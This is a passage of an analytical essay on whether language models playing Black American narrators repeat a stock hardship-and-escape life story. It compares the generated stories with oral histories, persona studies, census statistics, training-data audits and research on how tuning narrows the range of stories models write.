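The oldest of the four collections shows most clearly how much an interviewer can affect an account. Between 1936 and 1938, the Federal Writers' Project, part of the Works Progress Administration (WPA), gathered more than 2,300 accounts from formerly enslaved people in 17 states. The Library of Congress provides them free online. Interviewers usually wrote up the accounts from notes instead of transcribing them, and often spelled the speech in a heavy dialect of their own invention.

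Most of the interviewers were white. The people they visited were old, often desperately poor, and living under segregation. Some hoped the visitor could help them get a pension. They had good reasons not to tell a white stranger from the government what they thought of white people. Historians have long suspected that many accounts make slavery sound milder than it was.

Susan Hamlin, of Charleston, South Carolina, told Jessie Butler, a white interviewer, that her former owner had been a good man. When Augustus Ladson, a Black interviewer, visited her, she described savage whippings and the screams of families as traders separated them. A researcher who had only Butler's interview would count her story as fairly gentle. Other things could have differed between the two visits, such as her mood or the questions, but the interviewers' race is the obvious explanation for the change in her account.

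The collection has other distortions. Slavery had ended more than 70 years before the interviews, so everyone interviewed was unusually old, and many had been enslaved only as children. Almost a third of the accounts come from Arkansas, where the local staff were especially productive. The accounts describe slavery and its aftermath better than any other source of their size, but they are a poor guide to Black childhoods in the twentieth century.

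Interviewers affected the later recordings too, though perhaps less severely. Walt Wolfram, a white fieldworker in Detroit in 1966, told Farrington and colleagues that people often greeted his team with suspicion and assumed they were selling something. One white woman ended her interview when he asked a follow-up question about race. Wolfram thought the white participants were somewhat more agitated about racial tension than the Black participants, but he called this his personal impression. Black participants may also have had reasons to stay calm in front of him.

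CORAAL's files record the interviewer's ethnicity, gender and approximate age, and many also record how well the interviewer and speaker knew each other. Researchers could use this information to test whether speakers mention crime, racism or family trouble more often to some interviewers than to others. A model playing an interviewee has no interviewer unless the prompt describes one. Dunlap and McCoy's prompt didn't, so researchers can't match the generated stories with interviews by a particular kind of interviewer.

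### Going north

Hardship and escape are among the oldest subjects of Black American autobiography. Frederick Douglass's 1845 *Narrative* describes his flight from slavery in Maryland, and McAdams includes such accounts among the sources of the American redemption story. For many people in the twentieth century, the escape was a move out of the segregated South. Older speakers in the Detroit interviews describe that move in fairly plain terms, and some doubt that it was an escape.

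One woman born in Cuba, Alabama, in 1903 told her interviewer that she had lived in Laurel, Mississippi, and then Bessemer, Alabama, before coming to Detroit in 1962, when she was nearly 60. In the excerpt that Farrington and colleagues print, she mostly tried to remember addresses. She recalled a rural route and box number from childhood, and supposed that the house hadn't had a number. She also mentioned that her sister was in Detroit and very ill. She didn't say in the excerpt why she moved, because the interviewer only asked where she had lived.

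Other Black speakers in the same survey compared the North and the South. When an interviewer asked a woman of 54 whether she thought life was better for a person of colour in the North, she replied, "I used to, but I doesn't anymore." An inspector born in 1911 said the protests in Selma should have happened years ago. He thought white Southerners at least told you whether they liked you, whereas people in the North would be friendly and then "cut your throat behind your back". A program that counts violent words would also wrongly count this phrase, which refers to betrayal, as violence.

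Fieldworkers for the *Dictionary of American Regional English* (DARE), who travelled the country between 1965 and 1970, recorded a college-educated Black woman of 74 in Washington with her husband. According to the catalogue entry for the University of Wisconsin Digital Collections' *DARE Interview*, she talked about changes in the city's schools, the local job market and the difficulty of accommodating new arrivals, and her husband talked about his work with automobiles in their early days.

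## How do model stories compare with human accounts and population statistics?

Researchers have compared the grammar and emotional tone of generated interviews with those of CORAAL's recordings. As of December 2026, no published study seems to have compared their themes.

Dunlap and McCoy expected their prompt to produce more narrative text than a stop-and-start interview does. They reasoned that this would alter the flow of the content but probably not the grammar. That reasoning is sensible for a study of grammar, but the difference would matter a lot for a study of themes, because a life story has to start with a childhood, which someone chatting about the neighbourhood can skip.

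Other work with the corpus has also focused on language. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025), people compared generated text with exchanges from 30 CORAAL interviews, balanced by sex and drawn from six places. Each exchange was one remark by the interviewer and one reply, which is enough to judge dialect but too short to contain a plot. The closest comparisons of content use shorter kinds of writing, in which people and models answered the same questions about themselves or their opinions.

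### In-group accounts and out-group imitations

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, tested whether a model playing a Black man sounds more like Black men describing themselves or like other people's idea of a Black man. For each of 16 identities, they recruited 100 people who held the identity and 100 who didn't, for a total of 3,200 participants. The insiders answered questions as themselves, and the outsiders answered as they imagined a member of the group would. Of the 100 outsiders who imitated a Black man, 83 were white.

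Four models from 2023, including GPT-4, then answered the same questions 100 times per identity. They were prompted to speak from the perspective of someone such as "a Black man living in America". One question was what it is like to be a Black man in American society today. Others covered opinions on subjects such as healthcare and gun regulation. Most answers were a paragraph of four or five sentences.

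For every model answer, Wang and colleagues used software to find the insider answer and the outsider answer closest to it in meaning. They counted the persona as misportrayed if the outsider answers were closer on average by a statistically significant margin. They repeated the test with five other measures, such as overlap in wording. With four models and six measures, each identity had 24 comparisons on the question about life in American society.

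The white persona failed most often on this question, in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The persona with impaired vision failed in 18 and the non-binary persona in 16. On the political questions, the personas that failed most consistently were the non-binary person, the person with impaired vision, the member of Generation Z and the woman. Wang and colleagues don't name any Black persona among those the models misportrayed most consistently.

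This result counts against the expectation that models are worst at imitating Black people. The test could have detected a problem, because Black and non-Black participants gave noticeably different answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that models do badly with groups that outsiders mention more than insiders do. White people rarely mention being white, so much of the text that uses the label comes from other people. Black Americans have written a great deal about being Black, and a model can draw on that writing.

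But the test compares two distances, so a persona can pass even if its answers are far from those of both groups. The questions also concerned present-day society and politics, so a model that describes discrimination much as Black respondents do might still generate the same childhood for every narrator.

A further experiment suggests that the racial label contributed to the mismatch. When Wang and colleagues replaced "a Black man" or "a Black woman" with names such as Darnell Pierre and Ebony Washington, the answers often moved closer to those of Black participants, though a gap remained. There were exceptions, such as Llama 2's answers as Black men. Names helped less with white personas.

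All four models gave a narrower range of answers than people in the same group did, on nearly every measure and for nearly every identity. For instance, on a five-point scale of how challenging an answer made life in America seem, people's answers to a question might span all five points, while 100 answers from either GPT model tended to cover about three. Part of that difference could come from the scoring, since people rated their own answers and GPT-3.5 rated the models'. But the measures that compared the answers' meaning, which didn't depend on those ratings, also found less variety in the models' answers.

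Wang and colleagues also found that the models exaggerated the differences between identities, making them larger than in the outsiders' imitations. Generated life stories can correctly show that an experience is more common in one group than another and still make the groups look far more different than they are.

### Black personas and Black self-descriptions

Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Identities*, made a more direct comparison. They asked 126 people, 28 of them Black, to describe themselves, their aspirations, their defining traits, an average day, their core values and their skills. They then had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 answer the same questions in the role of people with matching demographic details. Each model did this four times per participant, with prompts that ranged from specifying only race to giving a profile that included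 age, gender, occupation, nationality and relationship status, which produced 1,512 personas in total.

The models' Black personas talked about being Black, and the words that most distinguished them from the white personas included "community", "resilience", "justice", "uplift", "jazz" and "atlanta". Black human participants talked more about work and the people they knew, and the words that distinguished them from white participants included "skills", "career", "tech", "friends" and "analytical". Narayanan Venkit and colleagues report that race remained the dominant theme even when the prompt supplied a full profile.

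Neither list includes fathers, poverty, gangs, basketball or the military. Their absence isn't strong evidence against the stock narrative, because none of the six questions was about the past. The study supports earlier findings of a vocabulary of resilience and community, but it didn't test for the narrative's plot.

The study also measured how much the answers within each group differed in meaning. When the prompt gave only race, the score was 1.388 for Black personas, compared with 1.878 for Black participants. The scores for white personas and white participants were 1.684 and 1.917. The models' answers were less varied than the participants' for both groups, but the gap was about twice as large for Black personas. The answers for Asian and American Indian personas were even more alike.

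These scores don't match the printed formula, which defines each one as the average distance between all pairs of answers in a group. For groups of this size, that average can't be much above 1, so the published numbers must be on a different scale. Doubling the averages would produce numbers in this range. The groups can still be compared if the same scale applies throughout.

A prompt that gives only race also guarantees some sameness, because it leaves out the differences in age, job and family among the 28 Black participants. Fuller profiles raised the models' overall score from 1.621 to 1.713, still below the human score of 1.910. The lack of detail affected white personas too, so it doesn't explain why Black personas had the larger shortfall.

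Differences in length probably make the human and model answers harder to compare. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues asked people for at least 500 words per question, or 3,000 words in total, in a survey that took up to 30 minutes. Few people can write that much in that time, so many of the human answers were probably much shorter than requested. A short answer about an average day may cover only work and children, while a longer one has room for heritage and community.

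Model stories can also be compared with characters that people invent, which can be stereotyped too. *The Impostor is Among Us* (2025) compared ten generated personas with ten written by specialists in human–computer interaction who had little experience of writing personas. The generated ones were clearer and more informative, but also more positive and more stereotypical. The study wasn't about race, and its sample was small. Still, human-written personas may be a fairer baseline than autobiographies, because a model playing an interviewee is also inventing a person.

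### College essays and survey answers

*Poor Alignment and Steerability of Large Language Models* (2025) compared college application essays by 30,000 applicants with essays by eight models. Naming an applicant's race in the prompt barely made the models' essays more like those by real applicants of that race. Essays the models wrote with and without such demographic details in the prompt were more like each other than like the applicants' essays.

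The essay study's result seems to conflict with that of Wang and colleagues, whose models did comparatively well with Black personas, but the two studies measured different things. Wang and colleagues tested whether a model's answer was closer to those of insiders or outsiders, while the essay study measured how close it was to the group's own writing. A model's answer can be closer to insiders' answers than to outsiders' and still differ from what insiders write.

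The essay comparison also concerned language more than events. *Algorithmic Tradeoffs, Applied NLP, and the State-of-the-Art Fallacy* (2025) had the same focus. It trained software to predict applicants' demographic characteristics from the kinds of words they used, then ran it on essays by GPT, Claude and Mistral. Such software has to assign each essay to one of the groups it was trained on, even if the essay doesn't closely resemble any of them. An essay could also use the vocabulary of a privileged applicant to tell a story about poverty.

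*Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (2026) compared 1,000 essays by a newer model, GPT-5-mini, with 1,600 by students at three institutions. The students' essays covered areas of meaning that the model's essays didn't, which are the "blind spots" in the title. The model was prompted as an excellent writer of admissions essays and given no race, so its essays show what it writes about when the applicant's race isn't specified.

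College essays would make a poor human baseline for hardship. Applicants know that admissions officers like stories about overcoming adversity, and many write them. If a model's stories with Black narrators included as many obstacles as Black applicants' essays do, both might include more than the same applicants would mention in ordinary conversation.

*A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) comes closest in method to the missing comparison, though it isn't about race. It compares the themes in human and generated answers to a survey question about how drone operators should handle people's data. The typical generated answer contained four themes, while the typical human answer contained one. Nearly 30 percent of people wanted their data deleted, but only 11 percent of the generated answers mentioned deletion. The generated answers were also more alike than the human ones.

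Length explains only part of the difference. The median generated answer had 31 words and the median human answer had 12, so the models used about two and a half times as many words but included four times as many themes. If life stories follow the same pattern, a model may mention poverty, danger and basketball on a page where a real speaker would stay on one subject. Counting themes per story would then make the model look more stereotyped partly because its stories include more subjects.

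Language models can generate distinct life stories for different people. *Stories of Your Life as Others* (Wigler, Tsfasman and Matej Hrkalovic, 2026) started with 290 real people who had completed personality tests. A model turned each person's scores, some biographical facts and a description of their appearance into a prompt of about 1,000 words. Another model answered as that person in an adapted version of Dan McAdams's life story interview. A third model read the interview and estimated the person's personality scores without seeing the original scores.

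The estimates correlated with the real scores at 0.75 on average, where 1 would be perfect. In a separate test, models had to match each story, with its biographical details removed, to one of five personality profiles. Two models chose correctly about 79 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Wigler and colleagues didn't compare racial groups or check whether the events in the stories resembled the participants' lives, so a model could express 290 different personalities through the same hard childhood. But the experiment shows that a long, specific prompt can produce narrators with recognisably different personalities.

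### A fair comparison of themes

A fair comparison would match each adult in the human sample with a model prompted to play someone of the same race, gender, city and birth year. Researchers would then put the interviewer's questions to the model one at a time, as Wigler and colleagues did with the questions in their 24-part interview. That way, the questions would not prompt the model to begin with childhood any more than they prompted the real speaker to.

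An interviewer who asks "So your daddy was at the Ford plant?" has already told the model about the father. Researchers would first have to remove such facts from the questions or mark any theme the interviewer raised, in the same way for both sets.

Birth year affects much of a person's life story. A woman born in 1936 could have grown up under legal segregation, while one born in 1999 might have had a smartphone at school. Birth years vary this widely even in the subset of CORAAL interviews that De Timmerman and colleagues used. They included only interviews by African American interviewers who were close to the speaker, because people may shift towards standard English with a stranger. This choice may also affect which themes come up, since speakers may tell a friend more but leave out what the friend already knows.

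Researchers should match the length of model and human accounts after the model has written its answers, since models often miss the length they are asked for. If a model's answer is much longer than the human account, they could compare passages of equal length or report themes per thousand words. Both methods are imperfect. For example, a rate per thousand words is misleadingly low for someone who mentions an absent father once and then talks about other things for an hour.

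The same model should also play white speakers and speakers of unstated race, with everything else unchanged. Adding interviews with real white Americans would make the comparison more informative still, because it would show whether the model exaggerates a real difference. Here are some invented percentages of stories with an absent father:

| | Black narrators | White narrators | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
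| Recorded interviews | 30 | 15 | 15 points |
| Model's stories | 60 | 20 | 40 points |

In this example, the model overuses the theme for both groups. The racial difference in its stories runs in the right direction but is more than two and a half times as large as in the interviews. Without the interviews with white people, researchers could see that the racial label affected the stories but not that the model had exaggerated the difference.

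Readers would then code the stories without knowing which came from people and which from models. Real speech is easy to recognise, so one group could first list the events in every text in the same plain wording, and a second group could apply the codebook to the lists. The lists would lose the tone of the stories but hide most of the clues to their source.

Black Americans should help choose the themes as well as code them. Shomir Wilson, who worked on *A Tale of Two Identities*, told Penn State that a "community-centered validation protocol" could help generated personas match people's actual experience.

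### How many interviews it would take

Suppose readers find an absent father in 8 of 10 generated stories and 3 of 10 human interviews. With samples this small, a gap this large can occur by chance more often than most people would guess.

Fisher's exact test calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least this large. Eleven of the 20 texts contain the theme, and there are 167,960 ways to choose 11 texts out of 20. If the source made no difference, each would be equally likely. In 5,860 of them, at least eight of the 11 texts are in the model's set. Another 5,860 produce a gap at least as large in the other direction, so the probability (*p*) is 11,720 out of 167,960, or about 0.07. Researchers usually require *p* to be below 0.05 to call a difference statistically significant.

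Twenty texts are too few to tell whether the model and the people differ, so a *p* of 0.07 doesn't show that they are alike. With 16 of 20 generated stories and 6 of 20 interviews, the percentages would be the same but *p* would fall to about 0.004.

Detecting smaller differences takes far more texts. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference between 60 and 40 percent, researchers would need roughly 100 texts in each set. A model can write a thousand stories in an afternoon, but human accounts are much harder to collect, and extra model stories don't make up for a shortage of human ones. If only 3 of 10 interviews contain the theme, the 95 percent Wilson interval for the human rate runs from 11 to 60 percent.

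### Do the stories simply reflect reality?

Official figures support part of a common defence of the models, which is that they only describe how things are. Many Black Americans did grow up with one parent or without much money, and a model that has learned this may be accurate rather than prejudiced.

In 2025, 41 percent of Black children in the United States lived with a single mother and 37 percent with two biological or adoptive parents, according to *Children's Family Structure, 2025* (Applegate, 2026). The remaining 22 percent lived in stepfamilies, with single fathers or in other arrangements. Living with a single mother was therefore the most common arrangement for Black children, but fewer than half lived that way. Among white children, 73 percent lived with two biological or adoptive parents, about twice the share among Black children.

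The stock narrative leaves out some family arrangements that appear in earlier Census Bureau figures. JBHE's *Census Report Details Racial Differences in Family Makeup in the United States* (2022) reports that a little over 5 percent of Black children lived with a single father. More than 15 percent lived with grandparents or great-grandparents, about twice the rate for white children.

The narrators, however, are adults who grew up in earlier decades. Someone who is 40 now grew up mostly in the late 1980s and the 1990s, and in the early 1990s more than half of Black children lived with only their mother. The figure would be much lower for someone born in the 1940s. If a prompt leaves out the birth year, it doesn't determine which rate should apply.

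These figures also describe who lived in the home, not whether the father helped raise the child. The National Center for Health Statistics asked fathers about this between 2006 and 2010. Among fathers who lived with a child under five, 70 percent of Black fathers bathed, dressed or changed the child every day, compared with 60 percent of white fathers. Fathers of all races who lived elsewhere did much less on average, but some saw their children often. A household survey would count many of those children as living with a single mother, while coders recording who raised the child might not mark the father as absent.

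Poverty is less common than the stories suggest, at least as the government defines it. *Poverty in the United States in 2025* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) puts the official rate for all children at 13.4 percent. Black Americans have a higher poverty rate than average. *Statement on 2024 Supplemental Poverty Measure Report* (Children's HealthWatch, 2025) gives a rate of 20.7 percent for Black households in 2024, using a broader measure that counts taxes, benefits and housing costs.

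The official poverty line in 2025 was about $25,590 for a family of three. When a generated narrator says the family "didn't have much", the family's income may still be well above that. The hard-working mother in one of Gemma's interviews would probably be above the line if she worked full time at the post office today.

Yearly figures understate how many people could truthfully tell a story of hardship. One child may be poor for three years out of 18, and another may live with two parents until the age of ten and one afterwards. Both could mention this in a life story, but a survey in most years of their childhood would have missed it. The right base rate for a life story is therefore the share of people who had the experience at any point while growing up.

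The escapes in these stories are much rarer in real life than the hardships. For example, about 1.3 million Americans are on active military duty, and roughly one in six of them is Black. That proportion is higher than Black Americans' share of the population, but active-duty members still make up less than 1 percent of Black adults. Including veterans raises that share, particularly among older men, but it remains well under a tenth of Black adults.

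Playing professional basketball is even rarer. The NBA's 30 teams have places for about 540 players, including those who split their time with a minor league. There are several million Black American men in their twenties and thirties, so even if they filled every place, only about one in 10,000 would be in the NBA. Careers are short, so the chance of ever playing is a few times higher, but it is still far below one in 1,000. College basketball scholarships are more common, and playing for fun is more common still. If a model's narrators regularly escape poverty by joining the NBA, the rate at which Black Americans do so can't explain the pattern.

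### Why an average doesn't justify a default

Even when a theme is common in the population, a model that uses it in every story overrepresents it. In 2025, 41 percent of Black children lived with a single mother, the most common family arrangement, and 37 percent lived in the next most common. A model that always picked the most common arrangement would give a single mother to all 100 of its narrators, while a model that followed the base rate would give one to about 41.

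Researchers can test the defence that generated stories reflect reality by checking whether the stories match population statistics as a whole, including those that don't fit the stereotype. If the stories reflected the 2025 figures, more than a third of the narrators would have grown up with two parents, a few would have lived with a single father, and some would have had a grandmother living in the home.

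Comparing stories with a known rate also takes fewer stories than comparing them with another small sample. If single mothers appeared in a model's stories at the true rate of 41 percent, a random set of ten would contain eight or more of them only about 1.5 percent of the time. But if the narrators were children in the early 1990s, when the rate was about 54 percent, this would happen about 9 percent of the time. A researcher could therefore reject the defence or fail to reject it using the same ten stories, depending on when the narrators were supposed to have been born.

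The stock narrative also combines several themes, and the combination is rarer than each theme alone. If four experiences each occurred in half of all lives, independently of one another, all four would occur together in one life in 16 (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5).

Real experiences aren't independent. The Congressional Research Service reports that in 2025, among Americans of all races, the official poverty rate was 20.0 percent for families headed by a woman without a spouse and 4.1 percent for married couples. The share of people with all four experiences could therefore be well above one in 16, and it would be one in two if the same half of the population had all four. Yet even among families headed by a woman without a spouse, four in five were above the official poverty line.

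Adding a rare escape to the story sharply reduces the share of people it fits. Forty-one percent of Black children live with a single mother. If, to use invented figures for the rest, half of them are poor at some point, half of those see violence in their neighbourhood, and one in ten of those gets out through sport or the military, the story would fit about one life in 100. It would be true of many thousands of people but would still be a strange choice for a typical life.

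A story that combines several stereotyped details may not seem strange to a reader, because details that fit together make a story more believable. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1983 that people often judge a detailed description to be more likely than one of its own parts, which is impossible. An absent father, sirens and a basketball court each make the others seem natural. A story about a poor boy from a fatherless home who becomes a piano tuner has fewer familiar connections, although such a life is possible.

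Base rates describe what happened to people, but people choose which events to include when they tell their life stories. A rate of 41 percent for single mothers therefore doesn't mean that 41 percent of life stories will dwell on a missing father.

### Leaving hardship out

Base rates justify giving some Black narrators a hard childhood, but not all of them. About a fifth of people in Black households were poor in 2024. A model that wrote only about well-off suburban families would leave these people out, and its stories would suggest that poverty and discrimination had ended.

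Models can make a life sound easier than it was. *Whose Story Gets Told?* prints two summaries of one woman's life story, one by a person and one by a small Llama model. The paper doesn't give the woman's race. She called her childhood very happy, but also described her parents' struggles with money and her two brothers' serious illnesses, which led her to choose a job that would bring in a wage quickly. The human summary includes all of this. Llama's summary describes a "happy and relatively simple childhood" and mentions neither the money nor the brothers. Nothing in it is exactly false, but it leaves out the reason for her first career.

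A ban on hardship would do the same to invented lives. A better target is for hardship to appear about as often as it does in comparable human accounts, and in different forms. For example, one father might die, another might work on ships, and a third might move two streets away and come to every school play.

Even if the stories matched population rates, they would still be stereotyped if the 41 narrators with single mothers all had essentially the same character as a mother. A single story also can't be compared with a percentage. A user who asks a model for one Black narrator gets one childhood, which may be believable, and can't tell from it that thousands of other users got the same one.

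## Why do models tell these stories, and what changes them?

Nobody has traced the stock narrative to a cause. Dunlap and McCoy attribute it to the training data, and they may be right, but they studied only the models' output. The companies behind the three models haven't published their training text, so outsiders must rely on open collections that resemble it and on experiments with other models. The narrative could come from the training text, the way companies turn a text predictor into a chatbot, the wording of the prompt, or some combination of these.

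### What the training text contains

A language model first learns from a pretraining corpus, an enormous collection of documents, mostly web pages. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas and colleagues searched 12 open corpora for African American English (AAE), using a program developed on tweets. The program labelled 0.007 percent of documents as AAE in RedPajama, an open reconstruction of the data behind the first Llama model. The share was 0.07 percent in C4, a widely used set of cleaned-up web pages, and 0.18 percent in the corpus where it was highest.

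The program may have missed some AAE, but it also labelled a lot of other text as AAE. When three speakers of the dialect read a sample of the C4 texts, they found features of AAE in fewer than half. Many of the others were lists of search terms and the names of artists such as Lil Wayne. The program did worst on the texts it was most confident about, only 23 percent of which contained any features of AAE.

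Much of the AAE in C4 is a poor guide to how people talk. About 12 percent of the AAE documents shared a run of at least eight tokens (words or parts of words) with hip hop lyrics. Deas and colleagues consider this a minimum because their collection of lyrics was incomplete, although some matches that short could be coincidence. Rappers often perform a character, but lyrics about the streets aren't labeled in a corpus as performance rather than autobiography.

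The readers also thought that 51 percent of the C4 texts with AAE features were probably not written by native speakers. Most of these didn't seem to be written by a person. The rest included forum posts with exaggerated dialect and companies' social media posts, one of which told customers to "Ball out by clicking the link below."

The readers judged that 28.9 percent of the AAE texts in C4 were unsuitable for a model to generate and that 24.5 percent were likely to reinforce stereotypes. Neither figure is very reliable, because the readers rarely agreed on either question.

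Filtering makes AAE scarcer. Of 16 automatic filters that Deas and colleagues tested, 13 were more likely to discard AAE than the English associated with white Americans. C4's list of banned words reduced the number of AAE documents from about 447,000 to 281,000, a loss of 37 percent, while the whole corpus shrank by about 8 percent. The list removed some offensive text, as its makers intended. Most of the filters were also more likely to keep CORAAL's transcripts than lyrics and tweets, so filtering isn't the main reason that ordinary conversation is rare in these corpora; people seldom put transcripts of it online.

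These findings explain the models' grammar better than their plots. Deas and colleagues counted documents written in a dialect, which leaves out most memoirs, news reports and sociology books about Black Americans because they are in standard English. A model prompted with the words "African American" can draw on all of these. To test whether the plots come from the training text, researchers would have to count how often that text mentions absent fathers and basketball scholarships when it describes Black people. No published study seems to have done this.

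Studies of American news give some reason to expect a lopsided count. The political scientist Martin Gilens found that Black people were 62 percent of the poor people pictured in three news magazines between 1988 and 1992, about twice their share of the poor. In a 2017 report for two advocacy groups, Color of Change and Family Story, the communication scholar Travis Dixon examined more than 800 news and opinion stories from 2015 and 2016. Black families were 59 percent of the poor families in the coverage but 27 percent of poor families in the population.

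Web corpora contain a lot of news, so a model could easily learn this association. But the link is an inference, because nobody has compared the stories of a model trained with such coverage to those of a model trained without it. News about poverty also wouldn't explain the second half of the plot. The basketball, enlistment and mentoring seem more likely to come from sports features, films and inspirational memoirs.

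### How a likely word becomes a likely plot

A language model writes a story by repeatedly calculating a probability for every possible next token, selecting one and adding it to the text. After "My daddy, well, he", the word "wasn't" may have a higher probability than "taught". Once the model has written that the father "wasn't always around", it becomes more likely to write about a mother who works too hard, then a shortage of money, then a way out. One early choice can therefore settle much of the story. The words "African American" are in the prompt, so they can affect every choice.

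Chatbots usually select each token at random, in proportion to its probability. If they always selected the most probable token, they would write the same story every time. With random selection, a model that gave an absent father a probability of 40 percent would include one in about 40 of every 100 stories. Prediction alone can therefore copy a bias from the training text, but it shouldn't make a common plot nearly universal. Something else has to raise the probability of the options that were already more probable.

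Tuning, the later training that companies give a model, may lead it to tell these stories. Companies first train the model on examples of good answers, then have people compare pairs of answers and adjust the model towards the kind they prefer. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), raters tend to favour answers that the untuned model was already likely to give, even when both answers are equally correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this "typicality bias" as a preference for familiar text over novel text. Predictable stories are easy to read, and raters reward them.

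The effect on probabilities can be large. A common method of preference tuning rewards answers that people like but penalises the model for moving far from its original probabilities. If *p* is an answer's original probability, *r* its reward and *β* the strength of the penalty, the best the model can do is to make the new probability proportional to:

*p* × e^(*r*/*β*)

If part of the reward is a bonus for typical text, equal to *α* × log *p*, the new probability is proportional to *p*^(1 + *α*/*β*) times a factor from the rest of the reward. Any bonus makes the exponent greater than 1, which raises the probability of the most probable answers at the expense of the others. The table shows this for four invented plots that raters like equally well apart from the bonus, treating each plot as a single answer.

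| Plot | Before tuning | After tuning, *α*/*β* = 1 | After tuning, *α*/*β* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard childhood, then triumph | 40% | 53% | 72% |
| Two parents and a steady career | 30% | 30% | 23% |
| A move to another region | 20% | 13% | 5% |
| A quarrel over a family business | 10% | 3% | Less than 1% |

Collecting more ratings wouldn't solve this problem. The extra ratings would only measure the same preference more precisely.

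### Do tuned models really tell fewer stories?

Stories written by language models, including strong recent ones, are much more alike than stories written by people. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) took 44 prompts from a Reddit short-fiction forum, along with stories people had posted in response. They gave the same prompts to ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. In each comparison, a judge decided which of two stories had a narrative more similar to that of a third.

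When the reference story came from a model, the judge chose a human story over another model's story only 9 to 17 percent of the time. When it came from a person, the judge chose a second person's story only 31 percent of the time, even though both people had answered the same prompt. Software did most of the judging, and it agreed with human readers about 82 percent of the time on 100 test comparisons.

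The ten models included three versions of a small open model, OLMo 3, saved at successive stages of tuning. The version tuned only on example answers repeated itself less than any other model in the study. This fits the idea that preference tuning narrows the range of plots. But Thennal D K and Hatzel couldn't measure how varied the model was before tuning, because the untuned version didn't write coherent stories.

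A second study suggests that a plot can dominate models' stories without being common in the training text. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) had four models write 20,000 stories in response to "Write a story" and similar requests. Just over half of the stories contained a lighthouse, and more than a quarter had a character called Elias. The name appeared about 900 times as often as it does in contemporary novels.

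Hamilton and Mimno then searched the published training data of the OLMo model. Among nearly 79,000 stories in its tuning data, only 3.8 percent contained at least one of eleven typical words, such as "Elias" or "lighthouse". The share was 3 percent in the first stage of tuning, 8 percent in the preference data and 11 percent in the final stage. Many of the other stories were fan fiction or had adult content. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that tuning teaches models to avoid such material, which leaves the lighthouse keeper as a safe choice.

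The stock life story could have a similar origin. A few polished, uplifting stories about overcoming adversity might influence a model more than thousands of other stories about Black characters. This is a guess, since nobody seems to have looked for such stories. Hamilton and Mimno also didn't retrain the model without the lighthouse stories, so even in their example the cause is strongly suspected but not demonstrated.

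Several results suggest that tuning is not the only cause. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) found that language models' predictions of people's survey answers varied less than the real answers. Predictions from a random forest, an older statistical method with no preference tuning, varied too little by a similar amount. When the researchers removed the safety training from three models, one lost 6.1 percentage points of accuracy, another lost 2.3 and the third hardly changed. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse* found that models trained on examples can produce text that is either less varied or more varied than the human text.

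An older study, *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (2024), is more directly relevant to personas. Hamilton concluded that GPT-3.5, a tuned chatbot, might imitate people from particular demographic groups less accurately than the earlier GPT-2 and GPT-3. Repeating the Black life-story prompt on a model before and after each stage of tuning would give much better evidence than any so far, and it would be easy to do, at least with open models.

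The cheerful endings are harder to explain. Tuning may encourage them, since raters may prefer hopeful stories and companies want pleasant chatbots, but none of these studies compares endings before and after tuning. The rising plot isn't limited to stories about Black characters or stories in English. *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026) describes popular Chinese models that repeatedly write about a hero who sets out, defeats an enemy and triumphs. Tuning may therefore produce the triumphant ending, while the racial label may determine which obstacles the hero has to overcome.

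### Reasoning models

The models in the interview study answered immediately. Many newer models write out intermediate steps first, which could in principle let them replace a cliché before it reaches the reader.

*Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (Lee and Lai, 2025) tests whether stereotypes also affect these reasoning steps. Lee and Lai, who had worked on the study of sameness in 52,000 short texts, adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which people usually sort words faster when the pairings match a stereotype. They told five reasoning models to sort names typical of Black and white Americans into "pleasant" and "unpleasant". The instructions matched the stereotype in one condition and reversed it in the other. Instead of timing the models, Lee and Lai counted the reasoning tokens before each answer.

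In all three race tests, OpenAI's o3-mini used more reasoning for pairings that went against the stereotype than for pairings that matched it, by 0.64 to 0.72 standard deviations. Qwen-3 8B did the same in all three tests, and DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-20b did in two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used more reasoning for pairings that matched the stereotype in all three. About 85 percent of o3-mini's refusals were for pairings that went against the stereotype, while 84 percent of Claude's were for pairings that matched it.

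Lee and Lai's study shows that racial associations can persist in models with safety training, and that different companies' training can have opposite effects on those associations. But longer reasoning isn't the same as prejudice, and they couldn't explain the difference in length from what the models wrote. Sorting a name as pleasant is also very different from inventing a childhood.

Newer models may have weaker associations. In similar tests on gender, *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models* (2026) found a substantial effect in Claude Sonnet 4 and little or none in GPT-5. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning lowers bias scores on a word-association test only in some cases.

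Less bias doesn't guarantee more variety, however. When De Timmerman and colleagues turned on reasoning in Gemini 2.5 Flash, its repeated attempts to continue a conversation became more alike, with average Self-BLEU rising from 0.71 to 0.82. A reasoning model might therefore replace the absent father with another detail that it repeats for every narrator.

### What the wording of the prompt changes

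Lutz and colleagues have tested the effect of prompt wording most thoroughly. They combined the three ways of assigning the model a role with the three ways of conveying identity that they found in earlier papers. They used these nine prompt types for 15 combinations of race and gender. Five open models from the Llama, OLMo and Gemma families wrote self-descriptions and social media bios, and answered 100 survey questions for eight of the groups.

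"Strength" and "resilience" were among the ten most frequent marked words for both Black women and Black men, along with "african", "rich" and "justice". The list for white men included "computer" and "beer". None of the words for Black personas referred to poverty, fathers or sport, but the personas were adults describing themselves and had no reason to mention their childhoods.

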